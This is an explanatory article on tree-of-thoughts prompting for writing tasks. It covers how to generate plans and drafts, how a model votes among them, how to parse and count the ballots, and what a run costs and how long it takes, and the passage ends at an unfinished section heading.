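# Tree-of-Thoughts Prompting for Text Generation

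## What the method is and where it came from

Tree-of-thoughts prompting makes a language model consider several options before choosing one. For writing, it usually has two stages. The model first proposes several plans and votes for one, then writes several drafts from that plan and votes for one of them. Yao, Yu and colleagues introduced the method in *Tree of Thoughts* (May 2023) and tested it on one writing task and two kinds of puzzle.

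Suppose someone wants a two-minute toast to a school librarian who is retiring after thirty years. A program sends the request to the model five times, each time prompting it for only a short plan. One plan goes through her career in order, another builds the toast around a single overdue book, a third collects things that pupils said to her, and the last two are versions of the same joke about silence. The program then gives the model all five plans and prompts it five times to choose the most promising one. The overdue-book plan gets three of the five votes. The model writes five complete toasts from that plan, and a second round of voting selects the one that the user sees.

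Each plan here is a *thought*, a unit of text that serves as an intermediate step. The plans, and later the drafts, are *candidates*. The *judge* is a language model, normally the one that wrote the candidates, prompted to compare them. Each of its answers is a *ballot*.

### How a language model writes

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each position the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, as *Read the Room Before Your Model Generates* (2026) sets out, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The program draws one token from that distribution, appends it, and runs the network again on the longer text. The probability of a whole passage is therefore a product, with each token conditional on everything before it:

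p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

Variety comes from the draw, and its main control is the temperature, T. Dividing the scores by T before softmax gives a token with score z a probability proportional to exp(z/T). Suppose a model gives "hotel" 80% and "spaceship" 20% at T = 1, a ratio of four to one. At T = 0.5 the ratio squares to sixteen to one, and "hotel" comes up 94% of the time. At T = 2 the ratio falls to two to one, and "hotel" comes up 67% of the time. When T is close to zero, the model takes its top choice at every step, and repeating the prompt gives more or less the same text. At a moderate temperature, five runs of one prompt give five different texts, which is how the two-stage procedure gets its candidates.

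A higher sampling temperature does not always produce better text. In *Before and After Temperature*, Parupudi, Ponnada and colleagues (2026) ran 500 creative prompts through a small open model at temperatures of 0.3, 0.8 and 1.5. Two stronger models, instructed to penalise incoherence, then ranked the results for creativity and put the 1.5 version last for all but one prompt.

The hotel and spaceship example comes from *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024), where the two words are possible completions of "Billy woke up in a …". Once the model samples one of them, it conditions on that word, and the rest has to be a hotel story or a spaceship story. The example is only an illustration, but the researchers also looked for such forks experimentally by resampling alternative tokens at each position in GPT-3.5's answers. On one trivia question, the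 likely final answer stayed correct until the 34th token, then changed abruptly to a wrong name. Some of the forks were punctuation marks.

A language model cannot take back a token once it has generated it. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) describes this as the main structural weakness of left-to-right generation, since an early mistake can spread through everything after it. A model that reasons at length before it answers can at least write "no, start again" in its working, but a finished text, such as a toast, has no room for that kind of correction.

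However, models do sometimes work toward a word they have not yet written. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment by Lindsey and colleagues on a couplet whose first line ends "had to grab it". The model ended its second line with "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the internal features associated with that word, the line ended in "habit" instead, so the rhyme word was already shaping the line before the model wrote it. *The AI Fiction Paradox* (2026) accepts this as genuine forward planning, but argues that such processes are better suited to local coherence than to the backward planning a whole narrative needs. That seems reasonable, since a rhyme is perhaps ten tokens away and the end of a story can be thousands. A written outline makes the longer-range plan explicit, so a judge can compare it with other outlines.

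### From one answer to many

Direct prompting sends the model a request and uses its output as is. Chain-of-thought prompting has the model write out intermediate steps first. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) illustrate the difference in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* with a problem about a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when the worked example in the prompt gave only a final answer. When the example also showed its steps, the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, which is correct.

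In one of their control experiments, they had the model give its answer first and its reasoning afterwards, and the benefit vanished. The steps help because later tokens can depend on them, so a plan for a piece of writing has to come before the text. Kojima and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, then found that adding "Let's think step by step" raised accuracy on a range of reasoning tests, even without worked examples. The equivalent for prose is an instruction to make a brief plan and then write the passage in a single reply.

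A chain is still a single path, and a bad first step ruins it. In the Game of 24, one of the puzzles Yao and colleagues used, the player combines four numbers arithmetically to reach 24. About 60% of chain-of-thought attempts had already failed after the first step, such as "4 + 9".

Self-consistency deals with this by sampling many chains of reasoning and keeping the most frequent final answer. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) sampled 40 chains for each problem, which raised PaLM-540B's accuracy on a benchmark of school arithmetic problems from 56.5% to 74.4%. The intuition is that correct reasoning tends to reach the same answer, while mistakes lead to different ones. But *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) finds that when a small model's most likely answer to a hard science problem is wrong, extra samples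 only entrench it.

Counting identical outputs has a more basic problem with prose. Five toasts to the librarian will all be worded differently, so the count will be a five-way tie. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that their method needs a fixed set of possible answers, and suggested that open-ended text would need a measure of whether two outputs agree.

Several such measures now exist. In *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation*, Chen, Aksitov and colleagues (2023) put all the candidates into one prompt and ask the model which is most consistent with the rest. *ModeX* (Choi and Li, 2026) works without a judge by counting the words and short phrases each pair of candidates shares, finding the largest cluster, and keeping the text at its centre. *Agreement in Representation Space for Open-Ended Self-Consistency* (2026) measures agreement between the texts' numerical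 representations, which can be close even when the wording differs.

All of these favor the typical candidate. That suits a summary, where an outlier is probably an error, better than a toast, where the most typical draft may be the dullest. Chen and colleagues found that asking for the most detailed summary instead of the most consistent one brought the result closer to human-written reference summaries. The two-stage procedure goes further and asks the judge which candidate is most promising for the task. Each vote is a number from one to five, so a program can again count matching answers, which it could not do with the drafts themselves.

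### Writing as search

The idea of solving problems by searching a tree is much older than language models. In the 1950s, Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon began to describe problem solving as search through a tree whose nodes are partial solutions and whose branches are the moves that change them. The whole tree is too large to explore, so the solver relies on heuristics, which are rough guides to which branches to explore. Programmers wrote heuristics by hand for the chess computer Deep Blue, and the Go program AlphaGo learned its own from training. Yao and colleagues used the language model's own verbal assessment as the heuristic.

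A *state* is the request together with the thoughts so far, written s = [x, z₁ … zᵢ]. In the librarian example, the first state is the request alone, and the state after the first vote is the request plus the overdue-book plan. *Depth* is the number of steps from the request to the finished text, which is two for the toast (a plan and a draft). *Breadth*, written b, is the number of candidates kept after each vote.

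Anyone who applies the framework has four design questions to settle.

1. **How to divide the work into thoughts.** A thought should be small enough for the model to produce varied and sensible versions of it, and big enough for a judge to see where it is heading. A single token is too small to assess, and a whole book is usually too big to come out coherent.
2. **How to generate candidates.** The program can sample each one independently, which suits rich material such as a paragraph-long plan, or ask for a list in one reply, which avoids duplicates when each thought is only a word or a line.
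3. **How to evaluate them.** The judge can rate each state separately or compare them all and vote. Voting suits qualities such as coherence that are hard to score in isolation.
4. **How to search.** Breadth-first search advances level by level and keeps the best b states at each. Depth-first search follows the most promising branch to its end, and backs up to an earlier state when the branch looks hopeless.

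Yao and colleagues chose quite different answers across their three tasks. In the writing task, the model had to produce four paragraphs, each ending in a sentence supplied in advance.

| | Writing | Game of 24 | 5 × 5 crossword |
|---|---|---|---|
| One thought | A short writing plan | One equation | One word in the grid |
| Intermediate steps | 1 | 3 | 5 to 10 |
| Generation | 5 independent samples | One prompt that lists next steps | 5 rounds of proposals, merged into a sorted list |
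| Evaluation | 5 ballots comparing all candidates | 3 ratings per thought: sure, maybe or impossible | A check on whether each remaining clue can still take a word |
| Search | Breadth-first, b = 1 | Breadth-first, b = 5 | Depth-first with backtracking, at most 100 steps |

The two-stage writing procedure is barely a tree. *Demystifying Chains, Trees, and Graphs of Thoughts* (Besta, Memedi et al., 2024) distinguishes self-consistency, which runs separate chains from one starting point, from a tree, which can branch at any point. The writing procedure branches twice, but the first vote eliminates four of the five plans, and the program writes drafts only from the winner. If all the drafts are poor, it has no step for returning to the runner-up plan.

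Breadth and backtracking accounted for much of the improvement on puzzles in the 2023 paper. In the Game of 24, keeping one candidate per step solved 45% of games, while keeping five (b = 5) solved 74%. Removing backtracking cut the share of correct words in the crosswords from 60% to 20%. The abstract compares the 74% result with 4% for chain-of-thought prompting. That comparison is not evidence about prose, for which the paper reports a separate and more modest gain.

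Keeping the writing tree so shallow is reasonable, because backtracking needs some sign that a branch has failed. A crossword gives a clear sign when no word fits the remaining squares, but a toast can be mediocre without definitely failing. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys later work in the field and concludes that tree search works best where something can reliably check the final result, as a unit test checks a program. Much of the newer work it covers uses Monte Carlo tree search, which estimates the value of a branch by sampling continuations from it, and the main successes are in mathematics and code.

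### Earlier planners and rankers

Both halves of the two-stage procedure predate 2023. The planning half comes from the search tradition that Newell and Simon began. *Narrative Planning* (2014) treats story writing as a classical planning problem. Given the rules of a story world, an algorithm looks for a sound and believable sequence of character actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. Later work used neural networks for the planning. *Hierarchical Neural Story Generation* (2018) produced stories from a short textual premise, and *Plan-And-Write* (Lili Yao and colleagues, 2018) had a model turn a title into a storyline and then the storyline into a story. The planned stories were more diverse, more coherent and closer to the topic than unplanned ones in both human and automatic evaluations.

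Generating many candidates and keeping one goes back at least to 2001, when Walker, Rambow and Rogati built SPoT, a component that planned how a computer system would arrange its content into sentences. A simple, randomised generator produced many possible sentence plans, and a ranker trained on human judgments picked the best. Best-of-N, the version now in common use, generates N complete texts and keeps the one with the highest rating, with no separate vote on plans. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) describes an early form of it for language models, offered as a simple alternative to reinforcement learning. The researchers sampled N summaries at a temperature of 0.7, scored them with a reward model (a network trained to predict which texts people prefer), and kept the highest scorer.

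Two earlier systems combined planning with selection. *Content Planning for Neural Story Generation with Aristotelian Rescoring* (2020) paired a model that generated plots with a set of rescoring models, each scoring one aspect of good storytelling from Aristotle's *Poetics*. *Re3* (2022) was closer to Tree-of-Thoughts. It prompted GPT-3 to continue a story piece by piece, ranked alternative continuations, and edited the chosen one for factual consistency with earlier passages. The resulting stories were 2,000 to 2,500 words long.

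The main contribution of *Tree of Thoughts* was a simpler setup. One off-the-shelf model proposes, writes and judges, so nobody has to train a ranker or collect human ratings first. Anyone with access to a capable model can run the procedure with a few prompts.

It is less clear whether a capable model still needs Tree-of-Thoughts prompting. The 2023 experiments used that year's GPT-4, and later models plan better unaided. *ConWriter* (2026), a story system that plans each scene and repairs inconsistencies as it goes, found that planning and memory aids helped models whose direct output was unstable. According to its analysis, a loosely controlled planning pipeline may hinder a model that already plans well.

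## Running the procedure step by step

A full run has four rounds, with five replies from the model in each: plans, votes on the plans, drafts, and votes on the drafts. Let x be the request, z a plan and y a draft. With five candidates per round (k = 5), five ballots per vote and a breadth of one (b = 1), the steps are:

1. Sample five plans independently, zⱼ ~ p(z | x) for j = 1 to 5.
2. Put all five plans into one vote prompt and sample five ballots, s*ᵢ ~ p_vote(s* | S), where S = {z₁, …, z₅}.
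3. Count the ballots. V(zⱼ) is the number that name plan j. Keep the plan with the highest count, z*, and drop the other four.
4. Sample five drafts from that plan, yⱼ ~ p(y | x, z*).
5. Sample five ballots on the drafts in the same way, now with S = {y₁, …, y₅}.
6. Count again and return the draft with the most ballots.

The sign ~ means "drawn at random from", and p and p_vote are usually the same model with two different prompts. Each vote is also a random draw, so the model can vote differently on the same five plans. The plan with the most votes is an estimate of the one the model would choose most often.

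The official code for the 2023 paper, Princeton NLP's *tree of thoughts llm*, has a setting for each of these choices and includes logs of almost all the paper's original runs. Princeton NLP warns that a more popular unofficial repository cannot reproduce the paper's results. Results vary between runs even with the official code. A repeat of the Game of 24 experiment scored 69%, compared with 74% in the paper.

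### What the prompts contain

The original prompts are zero-shot, with no worked examples. The plan prompt contains an instruction to write a coherent passage of four short paragraphs, the four required end sentences, and the line "Make a plan then write." It also specifies a format with two headings, "Plan:" and "Passage:". To get only the plan, the program uses "Passage:" as a stop string, so generation ends as soon as the model writes that heading.

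To generate the drafts, the program sends the same prompt again with the winning plan added at the end, and the model continues from there. Hugging Face's tutorial *Understanding and Implementing the Tree of Thoughts Paradigm* (2025), which rebuilds the procedure from the released files, shows that when the plan was left out, GPT-4 invented a new one and wrote from that.

Using one prompt for both the plan and the passage relies on the model to write the "Passage:" heading that ends the plan. *Lab 4b*, a teaching notebook, uses a small model (Mistral 7B) to write a press release about gift cards this way. One of the three plans it generated was most of a press release, with no "Passage:" heading to stop it. A separate prompt that asks only for a plan and sets a maximum length is safer.

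The vote prompt needs the request, the numbered candidates, a criterion, and voting instructions. The original criterion is "which choice is most promising". The judge has to analyze every choice in detail, then finish with the line "The best choice is {s}", where s is the candidate's number. The analysis comes first because, in chain-of-thought prompting, reasoning written after the answer gave no benefit.

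"Most promising" is vague, and anyone with a particular audience in mind can do better. For the librarian's toast, the vote prompt might read:

> Below are a request for a two-minute retirement toast and five numbered plans. For each plan, write one sentence on how well it would work as a speech to teachers and pupils. On the last line, write only the number of the best plan.

It is easy to leave the original request out of the vote prompt by accident. The program in *Lab 4b* includes only the candidates in its vote prompts, not the title and sentences that the press release had to contain. The winning passage lacked the title and put the required closing sentence at the start of the last paragraph instead of the end. The judge was not the only cause, since the runner-up had both faults too, but a judge can hardly check candidates against requirements that are missing from its prompt.

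Temperature, the token limit and caching can each spoil a run without an error message. Hugging Face's code uses a temperature of 0.7 and a limit of 1,000 tokens per reply. That limit is ample for four short paragraphs, but it would cut off a long essay, and it can cut off a wordy ballot before the vote on its last line. Some services store the reply to a prompt and return it when the same prompt is sent again, which would produce five identical plans, so the tutorial turns caching off.

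### Reading and counting the ballots

Each vote is a few paragraphs of analysis, and a short piece of code has to extract the number of the chosen option. The details of that code can change the result.

The version in Hugging Face's tutorial looks for the words "best choice is" and takes the last digit anywhere after them. In one of its GPT-4 ballots, two sentences of justification follow "The best choice is 1." They contain no digits, but if they had mentioned "Choice 3", the program would have recorded a vote for plan 3. The pattern also captures only one digit, so a vote for plan 12 would count as a vote for plan 2.

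*Lab 4b* uses a stricter pattern that accepts a number only if it comes directly after "best choice is". An answer such as "the best choice is Plan 2" would fail. In the notebook's run, all three ballots on the plans were unreadable, and the program fell back without warning to the first plan, a single line of fragments. It never considered the second plan, which had a proper outline for each paragraph. The code would also have chosen the first plan if two ballots had been unreadable and the third had clearly named plan 3, because it counts unreadable ballots together, as if they were votes for the same option.

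The program should read only the last line, accept only a whole number from 1 to 5, and discard anything else. It can then sample replacement ballots, up to a limit, and stop with an error if it still has fewer than three readable ones. Many providers also let a program force replies into a fixed format, in which case the analysis field should come before the number field.

All five ballots list the candidates in the same order. Hugging Face's version, which follows the released code, builds the vote prompt once and samples five replies to it, and *Lab 4b* does the same. If the judge tends to favor whichever plan comes first, that bias affects every ballot, and extra ballots won't cancel it out. Shuffling the candidates before each ballot and then mapping the votes back to the original numbering takes a few lines of code.

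Ties are common with five ballots. If a judge picked among five candidates at random, about 33% of votes would end in a tie for first place, nearly all of them 2-2-1. Some candidate would get three or more ballots 29% of the time, so a 3-1-1 result is weaker evidence than it looks.

In the tutorial's code, a tie goes to whichever candidate is listed first. The program sorts candidates by their counts, and Python's sort keeps items with equal values in their original order, as documented in *Sorting Techniques*. The first candidate also wins if no ballot is readable, because every count is then zero. A fairer method is a runoff in which the judge votes again on only the tied candidates, with an odd number of ballots if there are two. If two finished drafts tie, the person who asked for the text can also read both and choose.

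### A worked example

This example is an illustration, not the output of a real run. The request is for four short paragraphs that end with these sentences, in this order:

1. The key had been inside the piano all along.
2. Nobody in the village sells umbrellas.
3. She counted the stairs again and got a different number.
4. By Thursday the goat was back on the roof.

The model proposes five plans, and the judge casts five ballots.

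| Plan | Idea | Ballots |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A woman inherits a house and clears it out, one day per paragraph | 3 |
| 2 | Four neighbors describe the same storm | 1 |
| 3 | A burglar searches a house and finds nothing worth taking | 0 |
| 4 | A bad-tempered travel guide to a village where nothing works | 1 |
| 5 | A woman inherits a house and explores it room by room | 0 |

Plan 1 wins with three votes, and two other plans get one each. It also fits the last required sentence, which mentions Thursday, better than the others do because its story starts on Monday and reaches Thursday in the fourth paragraph.

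The model now writes five drafts from plan 1. Before the vote, an ordinary program checks the last sentence of each paragraph against the list. Draft 3 has changed "sells umbrellas" to "sold umbrellas", so the program removes it. The ballots on the remaining four drafts come out at two for draft 1, two for draft 4 and one for draft 5. Draft 1 opens like this:

> Ines arrived on Monday to find the study locked. She searched everywhere, growing more frustrated, until she thought of the piano. The key had been inside the piano all along.

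And draft 4:

> On Monday the solicitor gave Ines a house and apologized for the locked study. She tried the flowerpots, the tea caddy and the pockets of eleven coats. After supper she sat down to play something sad, and middle C would not move. The key had been inside the piano all along.

Draft 4 wins the runoff against draft 1 by two votes to one, and the user receives it. In draft 4 the required sentence explains something that has just happened, while draft 1 only repeats itself.

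Hugging Face's tutorial shows a complete run with GPT-4, for end sentences about a handstand, the smell of space, sign language and other people's perceptions. The winning plan, which described "an adventurous protagonist" who becomes an astronaut and meets a woman, received four of the five votes, and plan 4 received the other. The vote on the drafts was closer, with three votes for draft 1 and two for draft 5.

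Draft 5 had broken the rules. Its second paragraph ended with "It caught him off guard" instead of the full required sentence, and its third added a clause after the required words. It still got two votes, and would have won if one of draft 1's votes had gone to it instead. The tutorial's program didn't check the endings separately. Ordinary code should check any requirement it can verify, such as a word limit, a title or a compulsory sentence, before the vote rather than leaving it to the judge.

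In this run, wording from the plan also appeared in the drafts. Four of the five drafts, including the winner, used "protagonist" in their first sentence, a word people use to discuss stories but seldom to begin them. The exception, draft 2, began "Tom was a man of adventure" and received no votes. To help keep the plan's wording out of the drafts, the draft prompt can say that the plan is a private note and that none of its wording should appear in the text.

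### What a run costs

Only five of the 20 replies in a run are full drafts; the others are five plans and ten votes. The 2023 paper reported that each passage took about 4,000 generated tokens and cost $0.32, compared with 900 tokens and $0.07 for chain-of-thought prompting.

These two figures are hard to reconcile. If one plan and one draft together take 900 tokens, five drafts alone would use nearly all of the 4,000 and leave almost nothing for the ballots. The lengths in Hugging Face's GPT-4 example give another estimate. Its plans are roughly 60 to 90 words long, its ballots on plans average about 170, and the winning draft has about 330. At 1.3 tokens per word, and if ballots on drafts are as long as ballots on plans, the total is a little higher than the published total.

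| Round | Replies | Tokens per reply | Tokens generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans | 5 | 100 | 500 |
| Ballots on plans | 5 | 220 | 1,100 |
| Drafts | 5 | 430 | 2,150 |
| Ballots on drafts | 5 | 220 | 1,100 |
| Total | 20 | | 4,850 |

A single plan followed by a single draft would take about 530 tokens, so on this estimate the procedure generates about nine times as much text, not four or five. The ballots use slightly more tokens than the drafts, so shortening the ballots is an obvious way to reduce the total if it doesn't make the judge's choices worse.

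The proportions change with length. For an article of 1,500 words, with plans of 200 tokens and drafts of 2,000, the procedure generates about 13,200 tokens, six times the 2,200 needed for one plan and one draft. The ballots no longer add much to the total, but a bad plan wastes more tokens, so it is worth having a person check the winning plan before the program writes five long drafts from it.

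Providers also charge for the prompts the model reads, usually at a lower rate. For the four-paragraph task, the four prompts total about 3,900 tokens. Most of these are in the second vote prompt, which contains all five drafts and, in the tutorial's code, five copies of the same plan. OpenAI's interface can return five replies to a single request, but the Hugging Face service in the tutorial needed a separate request for each reply. A provider that charges full price for each request would bill for about 19,500 input tokens.

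The following calculations assume a price of $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million generated tokens. Prices differ between models and change often, so readers can substitute figures from a provider's current price list.

- The 4,850 generated tokens cost about 12 cents.
- The input adds 2 cents if the provider charges for each prompt once, or 10 cents if it charges five times.
- The whole run therefore costs between 14 and 22 cents.
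- One plan and one draft cost about 1.4 cents.

At the same rate, the 4,000 generated tokens reported in 2023 would cost 10 cents. These amounts are trivial for one toast, but 100,000 product descriptions of the same length would cost about $1,400 at the low end and at least $14,000 at the high end.

Models that reason before they answer can make the run much more expensive, because providers generally charge for the reasoning as generated text. If each of the 20 replies comes with 1,000 tokens of reasoning, the run generates another 20,000 tokens and costs 50 cents more, several times the price of the text the user might want to read. Turning down the reasoning for the ballots would save half of that, but it could also make the judging worse.

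### How long it takes

The five replies within a round don't depend on one another, so a program can request them all at once. The rounds have to run in order, because the judge cannot compare the five plans until they all exist, and drafting cannot start until one plan has won.

At 50 tokens a second, the 20 replies in the table would take about 97 seconds if generated one after another. With each round run in parallel, the user waits for one plan, one ballot, one draft and one more ballot, which is 970 tokens or about 19 seconds. A single plan and draft would take about 11 seconds, so running in parallel cuts the wait from nine times that to a little under twice, at the same cost. In practice the wait is somewhat longer because each round lasts as long as its slowest reply. *Lab 4b* gives one to two minutes for a smaller run of three plans, three drafts and three ballots in each vote.

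Voting is the only step where working in sequence can save money. Once a candidate has three of the five ballots, the other two cannot change the outcome, so a program that collects ballots one at a time can stop early. If the first three ballots agree, this saves the other two, but the program has to wait for three ballots in a row.

Writing drafts from all five plans while the judge is still voting on them shortens the wait from 19 seconds to about 15. But it means writing 25 drafts and discarding 20 of them unread, which raises the generated text from 4,850 tokens to about 13,450. Few writing tasks are urgent enough to justify the extra text.

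## Producing plans and drafts that differ enough to choose between

The two-stage procedure generates ten candidates and discards eight. This is worthwhile only if the candidates differ in quality. If five toasts to the librarian are equally good, even a perfect judge can't pick one that is better than the first.

### What the best of five is worth

Suppose the quality of a draft follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the judge always recognizes the best draft. The best of k independent drafts then has an expected quality of μ + σmₖ, where mₖ is the expected maximum of k draws from a standard normal distribution. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* lists values of mₖ. The last column below shows the gain when the drafts' qualities have a correlation ρ of 0.75.

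| Drafts (k) | Gain in standard deviations, ρ = 0 | Gain, ρ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 |
| 40 | 2.16 | 1.08 |

If independent drafts average 6 out of 10 with a standard deviation of 1, the best of five averages about 7.2. Generating eight times as many drafts, forty instead of five, raises that average by one more point.

Drafts from one model usually have a lot in common. They share the model's habits and its reading of the request, and in the second round they also share a plan. The quality of draft j can be written as

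Xⱼ = μ + σ(√ρ · Z₀ + √(1 − ρ) · Zⱼ)

where Z₀ is the shared part, Zⱼ belongs to draft j alone, and all of them are independent standard normal variables. A good or bad Z₀ moves every draft by the same amount, so choosing among the drafts cannot exploit it. Only the second term helps, and the expected gain shrinks to σ√(1 − ρ)mₖ. *The random analyst* (2026) derives the same factor for a set of analysis pipelines that share part of their random error.

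With five drafts and ρ = 0, the gain is 1.16 standard deviations. With ρ = 0.75, the factor is √(1 − 0.75) = 0.5 and the gain is 0.58, about what two independent drafts would give. Matching five independent drafts would take about 61 drafts at that correlation.

More variation in quality between drafts can be worth a slightly lower average, because the judge discards the failures. Suppose a cautious prompt produces five drafts with an average score of 7.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The best one should score about 7.6. If a riskier prompt produces five drafts with an average of 6.8 and a standard deviation of 0.9, the best one should score about 7.8.

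Choosing among drafts helps only if they differ in quality. Five drafts of a toast can tell different stories and be equally good. Most studies of output similarity compare wording or content, so they provide only indirect evidence of how much selection can help.

### How alike a model's answers are

In *Artificial Hivemind*, the best-known measurement of how similar models' answers are, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) had each model answer 100 open-ended requests 50 times at a temperature of 1. They converted the answers to embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning, and compared them by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical texts and close to 0 for unrelated ones. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were also close, with average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen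 wrote an identical motto for a self-help page: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

The similarity scores overstate the problem. Answers to one request share a topic, a tone and a rough length, so they score high even when their ideas differ. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed answers from 43 of the original models. Pairs that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them scored above 0.8. The original study's pairs did so two to three times as often, so some of the sameness is real. Neither study shows whether people would give more varied answers. Schaeffer and colleagues collected human answers in a small pilot, but suspected that most of the submissions came from language models.

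Their count of ideas is easier to interpret than the similarity scores. They collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 models, and another model labeled what each one compared time to. A river appeared in 80% of them. Among answers that gave only one metaphor, 85% used a river, and five random draws from that pool would all be rivers 45% of the time. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, so this is close to a worst case.

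Poems show a similar pattern. Matthews and Hamilton (2026), in *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, generated 1.1 million poems with 16 open-weight models. Every model used the word "light" in more than 40% of its poems, and Mistral's Ministral models began 16.8% of theirs with "in twilight's hush". But even the model that rhymed the fewest different words rhymed 3,794. The models can write much more varied poems than they usually do, which suggests that a better prompt could help.

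Much of the narrowing happens after a model's initial training, when developers train it further on human preferences. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, compared 6,874 pairs of answers that human raters had marked as equally correct. The raters tended to find the more typical answer more helpful, with typicality measured by how probable a model without that further training considered the text. In their analysis, training on such ratings changes the probabilities of equally good answers from p₀(y) to something proportional to

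p₀(y)^γ, with γ = 1 + α/β

Here α is the strength of the raters' bias and β is the strength of the penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. If γ = 2, an answer that was four times as likely as another becomes sixteen times as likely, just as "hotel" did against "spaceship" when the temperature fell to 0.5. In one open model, the diversity of poems (100% minus their average similarity) was 45.4% before this further training, 20.8% after its first stage and 10.8% after training on preferences.

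A model's clichés can come from specific training texts. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes work by Hamilton and Mimno, who traced recurring lighthouses and characters named Elias to 3,053 stories in one model's later training data. *PRISM* (2026) explains that repeated samples keep following the same paths, which makes rare but better outputs harder to find in a search. Its remedy is additional training, which someone who only sends prompts to a provider's model can't do.

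### Raising the temperature

Raising the temperature recovers only part of the variety lost to preference training, though it should recover all of it if the training worked just like a lower temperature. Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, looked for the reason in 14 models. They stopped a model partway through a text, forced it to continue with one of many possible next tokens, let it finish in the most likely way, and had a judge mark the result as valid or invalid. Tokens that led to valid results appeared far down the model's ranking, mixed with tokens that led to invalid ones. A higher temperature makes both kinds more likely, and the damage accumulates over the hundreds of tokens drawn for a text.

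Yun, An and colleagues, in *The Price of Format*, also found that outputs stay similar at high temperatures, and attributed this partly to the role markers that chat systems put around each message. Jiang and colleagues tried a temperature of 2 with min-p, a rule that removes unlikely tokens to keep the text coherent, and 61% of pairs still had a similarity above 0.8.

The 2023 experiments used a temperature of 0.7. A temperature close to 1 seems reasonable for plans, because a plan is short and an incoherent one should lose the vote. Drafts are longer and more likely to contain errors, so there is less reason to raise the temperature for them.

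### One list or five separate requests

Yao and colleagues sampled their five plans independently, arguing that asking for a list of plans is mainly useful for avoiding duplicates when thoughts are very short. They did not compare the two approaches on the writing task.

That argument holds only if the model uses the range of outputs it can produce. Samples are independent if one does not influence the next, but five independent samples from a narrow distribution can still be nearly identical. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a model had to continue a story from the words "Without a goodbye". Three separate requests produced three stories in which a woman named Elara vanishes and leaves a cold side of the bed. When the model was asked for several stories at once, each with its probability, the results included an email from a friend moving to Patagonia, the last star going out, and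 a DJ collapsing behind his turntables.

Asking for a list with probabilities is called verbalized sampling. In creative writing, it raised diversity to between 1.6 and 2.1 times that of separate requests, as measured by embeddings. Zhang and colleagues also had people rate pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| | Separate requests | Plain list | List with probabilities |
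|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

A plain list made a huge difference to jokes but almost none to stories, which roughly fits Yao and colleagues' rule. Both kinds of list lowered quality somewhat, but less in larger models, where asking the model to reason before listing removed the loss.

The benefit of the probabilities themselves is less clear. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that verbalized sampling did about as well as a plain request for all the answers, or worse. On simple questions with many correct answers, GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the answers in up to 100 attempts with the plain request and 87.2% when it also had to give probabilities. Those answers were short and factual, while the table shows a benefit for stories. Neither study tested writing plans, which are somewhere between the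 two.

For most purposes, it makes sense to request all the plans in one reply and then write the drafts separately. A prompt for the plans might read:

> Write five plans for a two-minute retirement toast to a school librarian, each 50 to 80 words long. The first can be the obvious one. Each of the others must have a different central idea and a different ending from the plans before it. After each plan, estimate the probability that you would have written it if asked for only one.

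The program should remove the probabilities before the vote, since they could influence the judge. Listing the plans in one reply costs about the same as requesting them separately but takes longer, because the model writes them one after another. At 100 tokens per plan and 50 tokens a second, the wait for five plans rises from 2 seconds to 10. The wait would be much longer for five full drafts, and Zhang and colleagues found that quality falls when one reply contains too many candidates.

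### Different instructions and different models

Telling the model to be original has a modest effect. Schaeffer and colleagues tested five rewordings of their metaphor prompt on 12 topics. One cast the model as a poet known for startling imagery, and another told it to work out what most models would write and do something else. With these two, the most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35%. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could easily be chance, and the share of unclassifiable answers roughly doubled.

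A more direct approach is to give each candidate its own instruction. One plan for the toast has to start from an object in the library, another from a complaint she often made, and a third has to be funny until its last two sentences. The plans are then very unlikely to be the same, but someone has to think of the instructions, and a poor one wastes a candidate. Using random strings takes less work. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) lists a technique called String Seed of Thought, in which the model introduces variation by making up a random string and then deriving its answer from it.

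Using several models also helps, because their tendencies differ. Matthews and Hamilton found the word "plea" in 26% to 53% of poems by Google's Gemma 3 models, depending on size, and in no more than 2% of any other model's. In Jiang and colleagues' data, the least similar pairs of models had an average similarity of 0.71, about the level that Schaeffer and colleagues found for different ideas. But the models should be roughly equal in quality, because a much weaker one adds variety mainly by adding drafts that won't be chosen.

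### How much a plan should settle

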